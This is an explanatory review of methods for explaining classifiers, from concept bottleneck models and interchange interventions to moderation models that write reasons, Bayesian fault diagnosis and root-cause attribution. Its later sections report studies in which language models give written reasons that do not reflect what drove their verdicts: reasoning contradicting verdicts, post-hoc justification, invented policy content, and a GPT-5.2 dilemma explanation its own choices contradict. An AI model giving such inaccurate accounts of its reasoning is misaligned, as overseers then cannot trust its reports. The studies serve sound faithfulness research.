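Deleting a term may not remove the pattern either. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to recognize people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 people. The model detected a larger share of these people among men than among women, by 12.8 percentage points on average. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other features partly stood in for sex.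 Also adjusting the baseline separately for men and women reduced it to 1.0 point. Setting a separate threshold for each sex did about as well, and this can also be done with a black-box model.

### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models need features that are meaningful on their own, and single pixels are not. For images, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the network in two. The first part takes a knee x-ray and estimates 10 concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part uses only those 10 estimates to predict a grade for how severe the arthritis is. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes. The concepts are therefore a mechanism-level reason for the grade, though only a partial one, because the step from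 pixels to concepts is still a black box.

The team trained these models on 36,369 knee x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For the x-rays, graded on a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. For birds, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% of species wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. Replacing the model's predictions for two of the x-ray concepts with a radiologist's readings cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This test was a simulation using readings already on file, so it does not show how well a radiologist would do with the tool.

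In one version, training put much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, and correcting the concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Koh and colleagues also stress that a correction changes only the model's estimate, not the knee itself. A model may rightly use swelling to predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, measured how much performance is lost by using a bottleneck. The study sorted 18,000 stars whose brightness varies into six types. Every classifier used the same 12 named quantities, such as the star's period and colour. Random forests and XGBoost both combine hundreds of decision trees.

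| Classifier | Accuracy | What an astronomer can do |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.8% | See the inputs |
| Random forest | 99.8% | See the inputs |
| Bottleneck, four numbers per concept | 99.1% | Identify each concept, but not correct it directly |
| Bottleneck, one number per concept | 94.4% | Correct each concept |
| The same with a linear second part | 90.7% | Correct each concept and read its weight |

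The main bottleneck model scores 5.4 points lower than the forest and seems to offer rather little in return here. Its inputs were already the concepts, so its first part had nothing to learn. The forest also takes only those 12 quantities as input, and an astronomer could change one and run it again. Yin recommends a forest with SHAP when accuracy and explanations after the fact matter most, and bottleneck models when people need to correct concepts or find out why a model fails on new data.

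A second experiment tested a real bottleneck, which learned the concepts from the brightness measurements of 2,500 stars. Its accuracy was 92.9%. Adding noise to the concepts reduced this to 52.7%, and replacing all of them with the true values raised it only to 68.5%, recovering about 39% of the lost accuracy. The paper's figure of 73.7% is 68.5 as a share of 92.9. The second part of the network had learned to use the first part's version of each concept, which could be far from the real quantity.

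### When a concept carries more than its name

In concept leakage, a related problem, the concept estimates carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain. Suppose a bird classifier passes on a score for "black wings" instead of a yes or no. Because it is trained to predict the right species, it may give one black-winged species 0.83 and another 0.91. An operator reads both scores as "black wings". If she changes the score to 1, she removes information that the second part was using, and the label may get worse.

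Accurate concepts do not rule out leakage, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out, so researchers test for it separately. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a model's accuracy with the best achievable from the true concepts and counts any surplus as leakage. Another test scrambles the concepts so that they no longer mean anything. A model that still beats chance must be getting its information some other way. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a new design passed this test, but a "label-free" model leaked strongly. This is a problem because label-free models get their concepts from a language model, which avoids the cost of having people label every image.

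A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label there is in the estimated concepts than in the true ones. One design scored 0.002, against 0.052 for the standard bottleneck, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. Correcting a concept in such a model may not change its prediction.

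The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews this remedy and several others. Developers can also penalize extra information during training, or specify which concepts may influence which labels. Some add unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes, but an operator can't read or correct the unnamed ones. All of these measures can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, so *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues for tolerating some leakage. An operator who is expected to correct concepts has more reason to want strict limits on leakage.

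### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that more readable models are necessarily less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on data with meaningful features. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

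Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a readable model might predict about as well as a complex one. Many outcomes are noisy. For example, one patient may die while another with an identical record lives. Noise limits how well any model can predict, and many different models come about equally close to that limit. For a complex function, there is often a simpler one that gives nearly the same predictions. So if the set of good models is large, it probably includes a readable one. The argument depends on the outcomes being noisy, and it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists.

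The heart attack survey supports the argument. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared 10 kinds of model, and the AUCs all lay between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine, which is readable, reached 0.8430. The choice of features mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model, since leaving out two features that often result from a diagnosis of heart disease lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. Readable models do lose some accuracy on other data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model had an AUC of 0.900 and a black box 0.917. Additive models do worst when the outcome depends on many features in combination, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

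A newer challenge comes from tabular foundation models, neural networks that can make predictions for a new table without task-specific training. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a ranking of models on 51 datasets, in which the best boosted-tree program, a relative of XGBoost, was only 37 points below the leader. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead on this scale means winning about 91% of comparisons, so a 37-point lead means winning about 55%. Foundation models have since moved ahead. *TabTune* (2025) found them typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a later version of the ranking in which a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular wins about 95% of its comparisons with 98 other methods. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts another model, LimiX-2, ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

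So a readable model that matches boosted trees, the usual standard in this debate, may no longer match the best black box. The heart attack study does not settle this, because the two foundation models it included are older. Newer ones may gain little on very noisy data, as Rudin's argument implies, but this needs to be tested. It would help to adopt one of her policy proposals, which would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

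Some researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves more readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the model's last step with a weighted average of past cases. An analyst could then see which earlier payments counted most towards a flag, though not why the network rated them as similar. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models.

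Additive models can also be harder to read than their supporters suggest. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor can realistically look at only the largest few for each patient. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps for pairs of features are often too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. Koike's model allows only simple, smooth shapes. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs.

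Readable classifiers are harder to build for images and text. An image of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little of the noise that can make many different models equally accurate, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields. She still thinks some readability is possible. One network she helped design classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and it is roughly as accurate as the networks it was built from. But bottleneck models for images often lose accuracy, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) acknowledges. A bank scoring payments can therefore reasonably ask for a readable classifier, while a social network screening posts will probably have to give up some accuracy to get one.

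## The view that reasons can be taken from inside the network or from its own words

A social network that wants reasons without losing the accuracy of a black box can have its engineers work out what the values inside the neural network represent, or it can use a language model as the classifier and have it write a reason for each verdict. Either approach might reveal the steps between input and output, which LIME and ReX leave out.

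People who have a network's code and weights know in a sense how it works, because they can follow every multiplication from a photograph to its label. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out in a blog post that people can't tell from this whether the classifier treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Engineers want a description that is short enough to understand and still matches what the network computes.

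### Swapping values between two runs

The post explains how to test such a description on a small network that adds three numbers without error. It has three internal units, L1, L2 and L3, and at first nobody knows what any of them does. An engineer guesses that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then adds the results. For inputs x, y and z, her guess is a small structural causal model:

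- S = x + y
- w = z
- output = S + w

She can work out from the equations what would happen if S came from a different sum.

| Run | Inputs | S | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, with S from the source | 1, 3, 5 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Suppose she thinks L3 holds S. She runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the value of L3. Then she runs it on 1, 3 and 5, but overwrites L3 with the recorded value, a swap known as an interchange intervention. If the network outputs 14, she has evidence that L3 plays the role of S. If the network and the equations give the same output for every such swap, for every variable, the equations are a causal abstraction of the network, which means they correctly summarize what its parts do.

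Another network could add the last two numbers first, so that L3 holds 8 in the base run and 11 in the source run. It also adds perfectly, so no list of sums and answers would distinguish the two networks. But the same swap gives 1 + 11 = 12 instead of 14, so the engineer's equations don't describe this network correctly.

Engineers often train a probe to find out what a unit does. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a quantity such as S from the unit's value, but it only finds a correlation. L2 might rise and fall with x + y even though nothing later in the network uses L2. A probe on L2 would then predict x + y, but swapping L2's value would leave the output unchanged. In Pearl's terms, probing is observation, while swapping is intervention. Probes still help engineers decide where to try a swap, since a large network has far too many places to try them all.

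A real network may only partly match a short model, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the equations predict. A network can get every ordinary test case right and still fall short on this measure, which suggests that it may behave unsystematically on unfamiliar cases.

Someone also has to propose the equations first. An engineer could reasonably guess that a fraud classifier combines "new device" with "new payee" and look for both. If the swaps fail, she may have the wrong equations, or the right equations but the wrong units. Developers can instead train a network until it passes the swaps, which builds in the chosen concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model.

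### From hidden values to sentences

Nobody could write three equations for what makes a meme offensive. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, use swaps for another purpose, to train a second network that explains a classifier in sentences. Their classifiers take an image and a text together. Each one condenses the pair into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and a final stage turns those numbers into a label. Training leaves the classifier as it is and repeats four steps:

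1. Give the hidden representation to a small language model, GPT-2, which writes an explanation.
2. Convert the scores that GPT-2 gave to possible words back into a list of numbers like the original one.
3. Feed that list to a copy of the classifier's final stage, and compare its label with the classifier's.
4. Pick a random 20% of the units in both final stages, overwrite them with values from another case, and compare the labels again.

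The program adjusts the explainer until the labels agree and the sentences resemble sample explanations. People wrote the samples for two of the three datasets. GPT-4o wrote the samples for the third, a collection of memes, and people checked them.

To test faithfulness, the team altered the hidden representation so that the classifier's label changed, and checked whether the explainer's label changed with it. The main score combines how often the labels matched with how often the explainer produced a recognizable label. The team tested four classifiers on detecting offensive memes, answering questions about pictures, and judging whether a picture supports a sentence. CAuSE scored between 25% and 81%, and it beat two simpler versions trained without the swaps in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and task.

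On memes with one classifier, for example, CAuSE scored 53% and the simplest version scored 18%. CAuSE's advantage there came from answering more often, not from being right more often when it answered. It named a label for 50% of the altered memes and scored 55% on those, while the simplest version named one for only 10% but scored 83% on those.

A bigger weakness is that the test checks the label and not the reason. For one antisemitic meme, the explanation was that it promotes "negative stereotypes about people who are Muslim", yet the label, offensive, matched the classifier's. The explanation might even be true if the classifier detects stereotypes without telling one group from another, but the score can't show this. Step 3 also uses more than the sentence that a person reads. Its input includes GPT-2's scores for words that GPT-2 did not write, and those scores could encode the label,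 much as a concept score can encode more than the concept it is named after.

The method is more convincing when it produces a testable reason. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm. CAuSE's explanation was that the picture is black and white, while people had pointed to the dark clouds. If the explanation is right, a colour version may well get a different answer, and anyone with access to the classifier can check this.

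Two annotators rated 150 explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they justified the classifier's label, with 2 meaning "fair" and 3 meaning "good". CAuSE averaged 2.49 and the simplest version averaged 2.29.

### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Interpretability research tries to explain how networks work. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, not only by how well it explains a model. They ask how precisely the work specifies an action and how well anyone has tested whether that action helps. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. A developer trying to fix a fault can do little after learning that layers 7 and 9 interact.

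They also want these methods to compete with ordinary ones. In one benchmark they cite, prompting or retraining a language model often controlled its behaviour better than methods that work on its internals.

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and ask only that the field keep track of usefulness. Some researchers think safety should be the only goal and see better performance as a risky by-product. Another objection is harder to answer: model builders have little evidence that looking inside models beats simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede this for many lines of research.

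By their standard, there are few successes for operators. Most of the successes they list are changes that developers made to models, such as correcting a stored fact or removing an unwanted behaviour. In one clinical example, radiologists felt able to use a system for extracting medical data because they could audit it. But that system combines GPT-4 with explicit rules, and the rules seem to be what made it auditable.

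Estimates of uncertainty look more useful. Researchers can find signs of a likely error in a network's internal values, and a hospital could use those signs to send doubtful cases to a doctor. This helps the doctor decide when to distrust the flag, even without a reason for it.

### Classifiers that write down their reasons

A language model can classify a post and justify the verdict in the same output. One such model is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download and run. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An ordinary moderation classifier learns the policy only from thousands of posts that people have labelled under it, so it must be retrained to apply a new rule. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum can change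 its rule about cheating by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

OpenAI runs an internal version, Safety Reasoner, in its own products. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content that may concern a topic such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it against detailed categories. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. The company concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

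Suppose a forum member posts "Selling aimbot, message me". The classifier might write that rule 2 bans offers to sell cheats and that this post makes such an offer. A moderator can check both claims by reading the rule and the post, but can't check a feature attribution that way. If the post does break rule 2, removing it is right regardless of what caused the verdict. The cause still matters for other posts, because if the classifier was reacting to the writer's dialect, it will also flag innocent posts in that dialect, and it may write a plausible reason for each.

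The first test of a written reason is whether it names the right rule. When given several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right about all of them in 46.3% of cases, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

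In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, and the chatbot had typically broken about six. A model got credit only for listing exactly the broken rules. In the hardest version, the team rewrote the rules in terms of an invented framework so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about safety in training. The table shows the share of exact matches.

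| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% is the most useful result for anyone setting up such a system. Much of the smaller model's difficulty came from keeping track of a long policy, so it did far better once someone had matched the exceptions to their rules. A common mistake with independent rules was matching a keyword but missing the context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view.

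Exact matching is a strict standard. Language models also wrote the conversations, the rules and the answer key. Human experts agreed with a little over 90% of the labels they reviewed, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

Even when the reasoning is sound, the verdict may not follow from it. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe moderation models that identified a request as harmful in their reasoning but gave the verdict "safe", and models that blocked content their reasoning had cleared. They check whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it. Training on examples that passed both checks reduced both kinds of mismatch. They then found the parts of the network most involved in the reasoning and in the verdict, and trained those parts to agree with each other, which reduced the mismatches further. Accuracy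 hardly changed. On harmful prompts, their larger model had an average F1 score of 81.6, compared with 80.8 for an earlier reasoning model of similar size. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct.

Some newer designs specify what a reason must contain. In *SingGuard* (2026), an "unsafe" verdict must include the rule and the evidence, and a "safe" verdict must show that no rule applies. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a mode that saves time by writing reasons only for cases that the model predicts will be difficult. A moderator would then get no reason for a difficult case that the model predicted would be easy.

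### Does the reason predict the next verdict?

A reason can pass all these checks even if it did not produce the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model's answer depended on. In early tests, they added a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model mentioned it. Newer models are swayed by such hints less and less often, so researchers now learn little from these tests.

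Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, alter the facts of the case instead. A language model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The team then takes another real record that differs in one or two features, such as age. A second model predicts what the first will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals what the answer depended on, the prediction should improve. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

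gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The explanations are therefore informative, but they leave most of the errors uncorrected. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For one model, perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

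Some explanations misled the predictor models. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictor models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

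Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, but the small size of the difference matters more to an operator, because it means any capable model's explanation of the case would include most of the same information. The predictors were language models, so people might learn more or less from the same explanations.

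A model can also explain a decision by showing what would change it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had ten open models label a text, make the smallest edit that should change the label, and then label the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

When the team had the models name the key evidence before editing it, the edits came closer to the passages that people had marked as important but tended to change the label less often. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues similarly found that the explanations most like human ones often matched the classifier less well. An operator who judges explanations by how sensible they sound may therefore prefer the wrong ones.

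The written reasoning may also have no effect on the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, studied small moderation models that write their reasoning before the verdict. Regenerating the reasoning changed only about 5% of verdicts, and a probe could predict the verdict from the model's internal state near the start of the reasoning. Na also trained the same base model with and without reasoning, and the F1 scores were 81.35 with it and 81.42 without. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that regenerating the reasoning changed 2.5% of verdicts on text.

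The low percentages prove little by themselves. An accountant who adds up a column twice should get the same total, and nobody would conclude from this that the working was for show. The comparison between the two trained models is better evidence. Together, the results suggest that the reasoning in these small models mostly justifies a verdict already reached. Na still thinks the reasoning has some value, because an operator can audit it.

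A more direct test is to rewrite the reasoning to support a different answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version in which the model edits its own explanation this way, then answers again after reading the edited explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows whatever it reads would also pass.

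Reasoning seems to matter when the rules are complicated. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with low and very high reasoning effort. The extra effort made little difference with independent rules. It added 5.5 points on a looser matching score with exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 with the invented framework. But recent models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning may leave out steps that mattered.

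### What an operator can use today

A nurse or fraud analyst will rarely see the result of a swap. Tests on internals need a specialist with a hypothesis and the network's weights, which vendors of the most powerful models usually keep private. Operators benefit indirectly, for example when developers find that a clinical model relies on patients' demographic details and correct it before release. CAuSE produces sentences an operator could read, but each classifier and dataset needs its own explainer and its own set of sample explanations.

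Written reasons are available now, and a moderator can check one by looking up the rule it cites, finding the passage, and deciding whether the passage breaks the rule. She can also test whether it was the real reason by deleting the passage and running the classifier again. For example, if the reason cites an offer to sell an aimbot and the verdict is still "violation" after she deletes the offer, the reason was wrong or incomplete.

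The pump case is harder because the control-room operator can't see inside the strainer, whereas the moderator has the whole post in front of her. A language model given the flag and the sensor readings might write that debris has probably clogged the strainer, and might even suggest reading the local gauge, because it has learned from many texts about pumps. That is more than a feature attribution offers, but the model can only guess whether the strainer is clogged or the transmitter is drifting unless some measurement distinguishes the two.

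## The view that explanation needs a model of the situation: estimating state and attributing causes

Querying a classifier, reading it or looking inside it explains the classifier. An operator standing next to a pump needs an explanation of the pump. Some researchers think this should come from a separate model of the situation, which treats the classifier's score as one more piece of evidence. A system of this kind works in layers:

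| Layer | Takes in | Produces | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimation | Sensor readings, the classifier's score, the previous estimate | A probability for each condition the pump could be in | The readings and how far each one moved the estimate |
| Cause attribution | The estimate, the event to explain, a causal model | Candidate causes, ranked or with shares | The version of the model and the causes it ruled out |
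| Intervention mapping | The candidate causes, the actions that are possible and permitted | An action, a further check or a referral to a person | The options considered and what happened afterwards |

The best reason to separate the layers is that they are for different kinds of question. A classifier trained on past records can help identify the plant's condition, but records alone are almost never enough to settle questions about causes and actions. If engineers build the layers separately, everyone can see which answers are based on data and which on someone's knowledge of the plant.

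Separating state estimation from causal attribution also makes mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose an operator switches strainers and nothing improves. The records show whether a false reading made the state estimate wrong, whether the estimate was right but the attributed cause was wrong, or whether the switch itself failed. If the system had stored only a score, all three would look like false alarms. The plant can also replace its classifier without changing the causal model, or add a valve to the model without retraining the classifier.

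This approach requires somebody to build a model for each kind of pump, patient or account. A model of the situation also doesn't explain why the classifier raised the flag. A customer who suspects that a bank's classifier penalizes foreign names can't find out from a model of card theft, even an excellent one.

### Estimating the state of a pump

The usual tool for state estimation is Bayes' rule. An engineer lists the possible states, gives each a starting probability, and specifies how likely each signal is in each state. Suppose a second invented pump is either normal or has one of two faults, a worn bearing or a blocked filter. One sensor detects high vibration and another detects low flow, and both signals have just appeared. Within each state, the two signals are independent.

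| | Normal | Worn bearing | Blocked filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Probability of high vibration | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of low flow | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three | 0.00225 | 0.0064 | 0.0054 |
| Probability given both signals | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The last row divides each product by their total, 0.01405, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A worn bearing is now the most likely state, followed closely by a blocked filter. A normal pump gives both signals at once only one time in 400, but normal pumps are so common that this pump could still plausibly be normal.

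A well-calibrated classifier that uses the same two signals to recognize abnormal pumps would give a score of 0.84. The score is correct, but it does not show which of two faults the pump has, and the two need different repairs. A feature attribution would not show this either, since each signal raises the score whichever fault is present.

It is also easy to see how each reading affects the estimate. Based on vibration alone, the probability of a worn bearing would be 39% and that of a blocked filter 7%. Adding the low flow reading raises the probability of a blocked filter to 38%. If an operator distrusts the flow sensor and removes its reading, the probability that the pump is normal goes back up to 54%.

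The engineer can use a classifier's flag in the calculation like any other signal if someone has measured how often the classifier raises it in each state, and if the flag adds new information. Suppose the classifier computed the flag from the same vibration and flow readings, but the engineer enters it as an independent third signal that appears in 5% of normal pumps and 90% of faulty ones. Counting the same readings twice lowers the calculated probability that the pump is normal from 16% to 1% without any new evidence.

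Engineers can often get the structure of such a model from drawings. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, describes a network that Taal and Itard proposed in 2020 for finding faults in heating and ventilation systems. Its arrows run from faults to symptoms, and the pipe and instrument diagrams show which fault can produce which symptom. The probabilities are harder to obtain, particularly for rare faults.

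The state also has to carry over from one moment to the next. A dynamic Bayesian network does this by repeating the model at each time step and linking the steps with transition probabilities. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) uses such a network to model how aware nuclear plant operators are of their situation. In this model, stress and attention change over time, while training and procedure quality stay fixed.

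Suppose a normal pump has a 1% chance per hour of developing each fault, and faults last until someone repairs them. An hour after the first readings, vibration is still high but flow is back to normal. Updating the previous estimate with the new readings raises the probability of a worn bearing to 96%. Starting again from the original probabilities and using only the new readings would give 37%.

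That confidence depends on each hour's readings being new evidence. A vibration sensor stuck on "high" would produce the same reading every hour, and because the model has no state for a broken sensor, the probability it assigns to a worn bearing would keep rising. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) raises the general objection that methods of this kind cannot diagnose a fault that nobody has modelled. An engineer can add a state called "other", but then has to guess what readings it would produce.

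### Diagnosis without a list of faults

Consistency-based diagnosis avoids this problem by describing only how the parts behave when they work. The computer scientist Ray Reiter put it into formal logic in 1987. The program assumes that every part is working and derives what the instruments should read. If the actual readings contradict this, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure would remove the contradiction, and a minimal diagnosis contains no smaller diagnosis.

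*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) illustrates this with a circuit of two logic gates. The first gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The second outputs 1 if it receives a 1 from the first gate or from a separate wire. The wire carries a 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. Assuming that the first gate is broken does not remove this contradiction, because the wire alone should make the second gate output 1. Assuming that the second gate is broken does remove it, so the only minimal diagnosis is that the second gate is broken.

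The method suits the cooling-water pump from earlier, whose transmitter had drifted. Suppose the transmitter reads low while the local gauge reads normal. Three rules describe the working parts:

- If the strainer is clear, the pressure is normal.
- If the transmitter works, it shows the true pressure.
- If the gauge works, it shows the true pressure.

A faulty transmitter alone would explain both readings. A clogged strainer would explain them only if the gauge were also broken, because a working gauge would read low too. These are the two minimal diagnoses, and finding them does not require describing how a transmitter fails.

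Bertossi proves that these diagnoses correspond exactly to actual causes, the factors that made the difference in one particular case. The outcome to explain is the contradiction, and each possible change is to declare a part faulty. A part is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and the other parts in that diagnosis must also be declared faulty to remove the contradiction. Its degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it. The transmitter therefore has responsibility 1, and the strainer and gauge have 1/2 each.

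Responsibility lets engineers rank possible causes, which plain diagnosis does not, but the ranking counts faults and ignores how common they are. Suppose the transmitter is faulty in 1 hour out of 1,000, the strainer is clogged in 8 out of 100 and the gauge is broken in 5 out of 100. If the faults are independent, the strainer and gauge fail together more than four times as often as the transmitter fails alone. An operator who ranked causes by responsibility would still check the transmitter first. Engineers can use consistency to list the possible causes, but they need probabilities to rank them correctly.

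The same logic works on a classifier. Bertossi treats an unwanted output as the malfunction and the input values as the suspect parts, and the resulting diagnoses are the changes to the input that would reverse the decision. This requires only querying the classifier. The logic explains whatever its rules describe, so an operator gets reasons about the pump only if the rules cover it.

### Tracing an unusual event to its source

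Logic gates either work or fail, but many quantities just become unusually large. When a website slows down, its web server, database and payment service may all be slow, because each waits for another. The one furthest from normal may not be the cause, as *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) shows with a small example.

Each delay in this example is measured as a difference from its usual value. The website's delay is the sum of the database's delay and the web server's own delay, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. One day the database is 2 above normal and the web server adds 1, so the website is 3 above normal. The website's standard deviation is √2, about 1.4, so its delay is 2.1 standard deviations above normal, compared with 2 for the database. The website is therefore a stronger outlier than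 the database, even though the database contributed most of the delay.

A later version of the method, by Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, starts from a structural causal model in which each variable has its own noise term, standing for everything outside the model that affects it. The method asks whether the event would still have been so extreme if the noise at one variable had been ordinary. It first scores how rare the event is:

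S = −log P(an event at least this extreme)

It then replaces the noise terms one at a time with random draws from their normal range. The contribution of variable j, when the variables in set I already have random noise, is

C(j | I) = log [ P_I / P_(I ∪ {j}) ]

where P_I is the probability of an event at least this extreme when the noise in I is random and the rest keeps the values it actually had. The method then averages each variable's contribution over all possible orders, with the same formula as SHAP, and the averages add up to S. In the website example, the calculation needs four probabilities of a total delay of at least 3:

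| What is random | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The web server's delay, with the database kept at 2 | 15.9% |
| The database's delay, with the web server kept at 1 | 2.3% |
| Both | 1.7% |

If the database comes first, it contributes log(100/2.3), or 3.8. If it comes second, it contributes log(15.9/1.7), or 2.2. The average is about 3.0 out of a total of 4.1, so the database gets 74% of the blame and the web server 26%.

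This method attributes an event in the world to its causes, whereas SHAP would attribute a classifier's score to its inputs. It also distinguishes a problem that starts at a variable from one that the variable only passes on, which helps someone decide where to send a repair crew. In the pump example, it could tell a clogged strainer from a drifting transmitter, but only if something else also measures the pressure, because it infers the noise at each variable from observed values.

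Rare conditions get most of the blame. If an accident requires two independent conditions, one present 1 day in 10 and the other 1 day in 100, the rarer condition gets two-thirds of the blame. This fits how people look for what was different on the day of an accident. It can also draw attention away from the common condition, which may be much easier to remove.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random simulated systems, where it ranked the true causes better than picking the largest outliers did. They also applied it to four days of extreme flow on an English river, measured just below the point where three rivers meet. The method attributed the extreme flow almost entirely to the flows upstream. This result is sensible, but the test was not demanding, because the team had assumed that the flow there was the sum of the three rivers plus a remainder.

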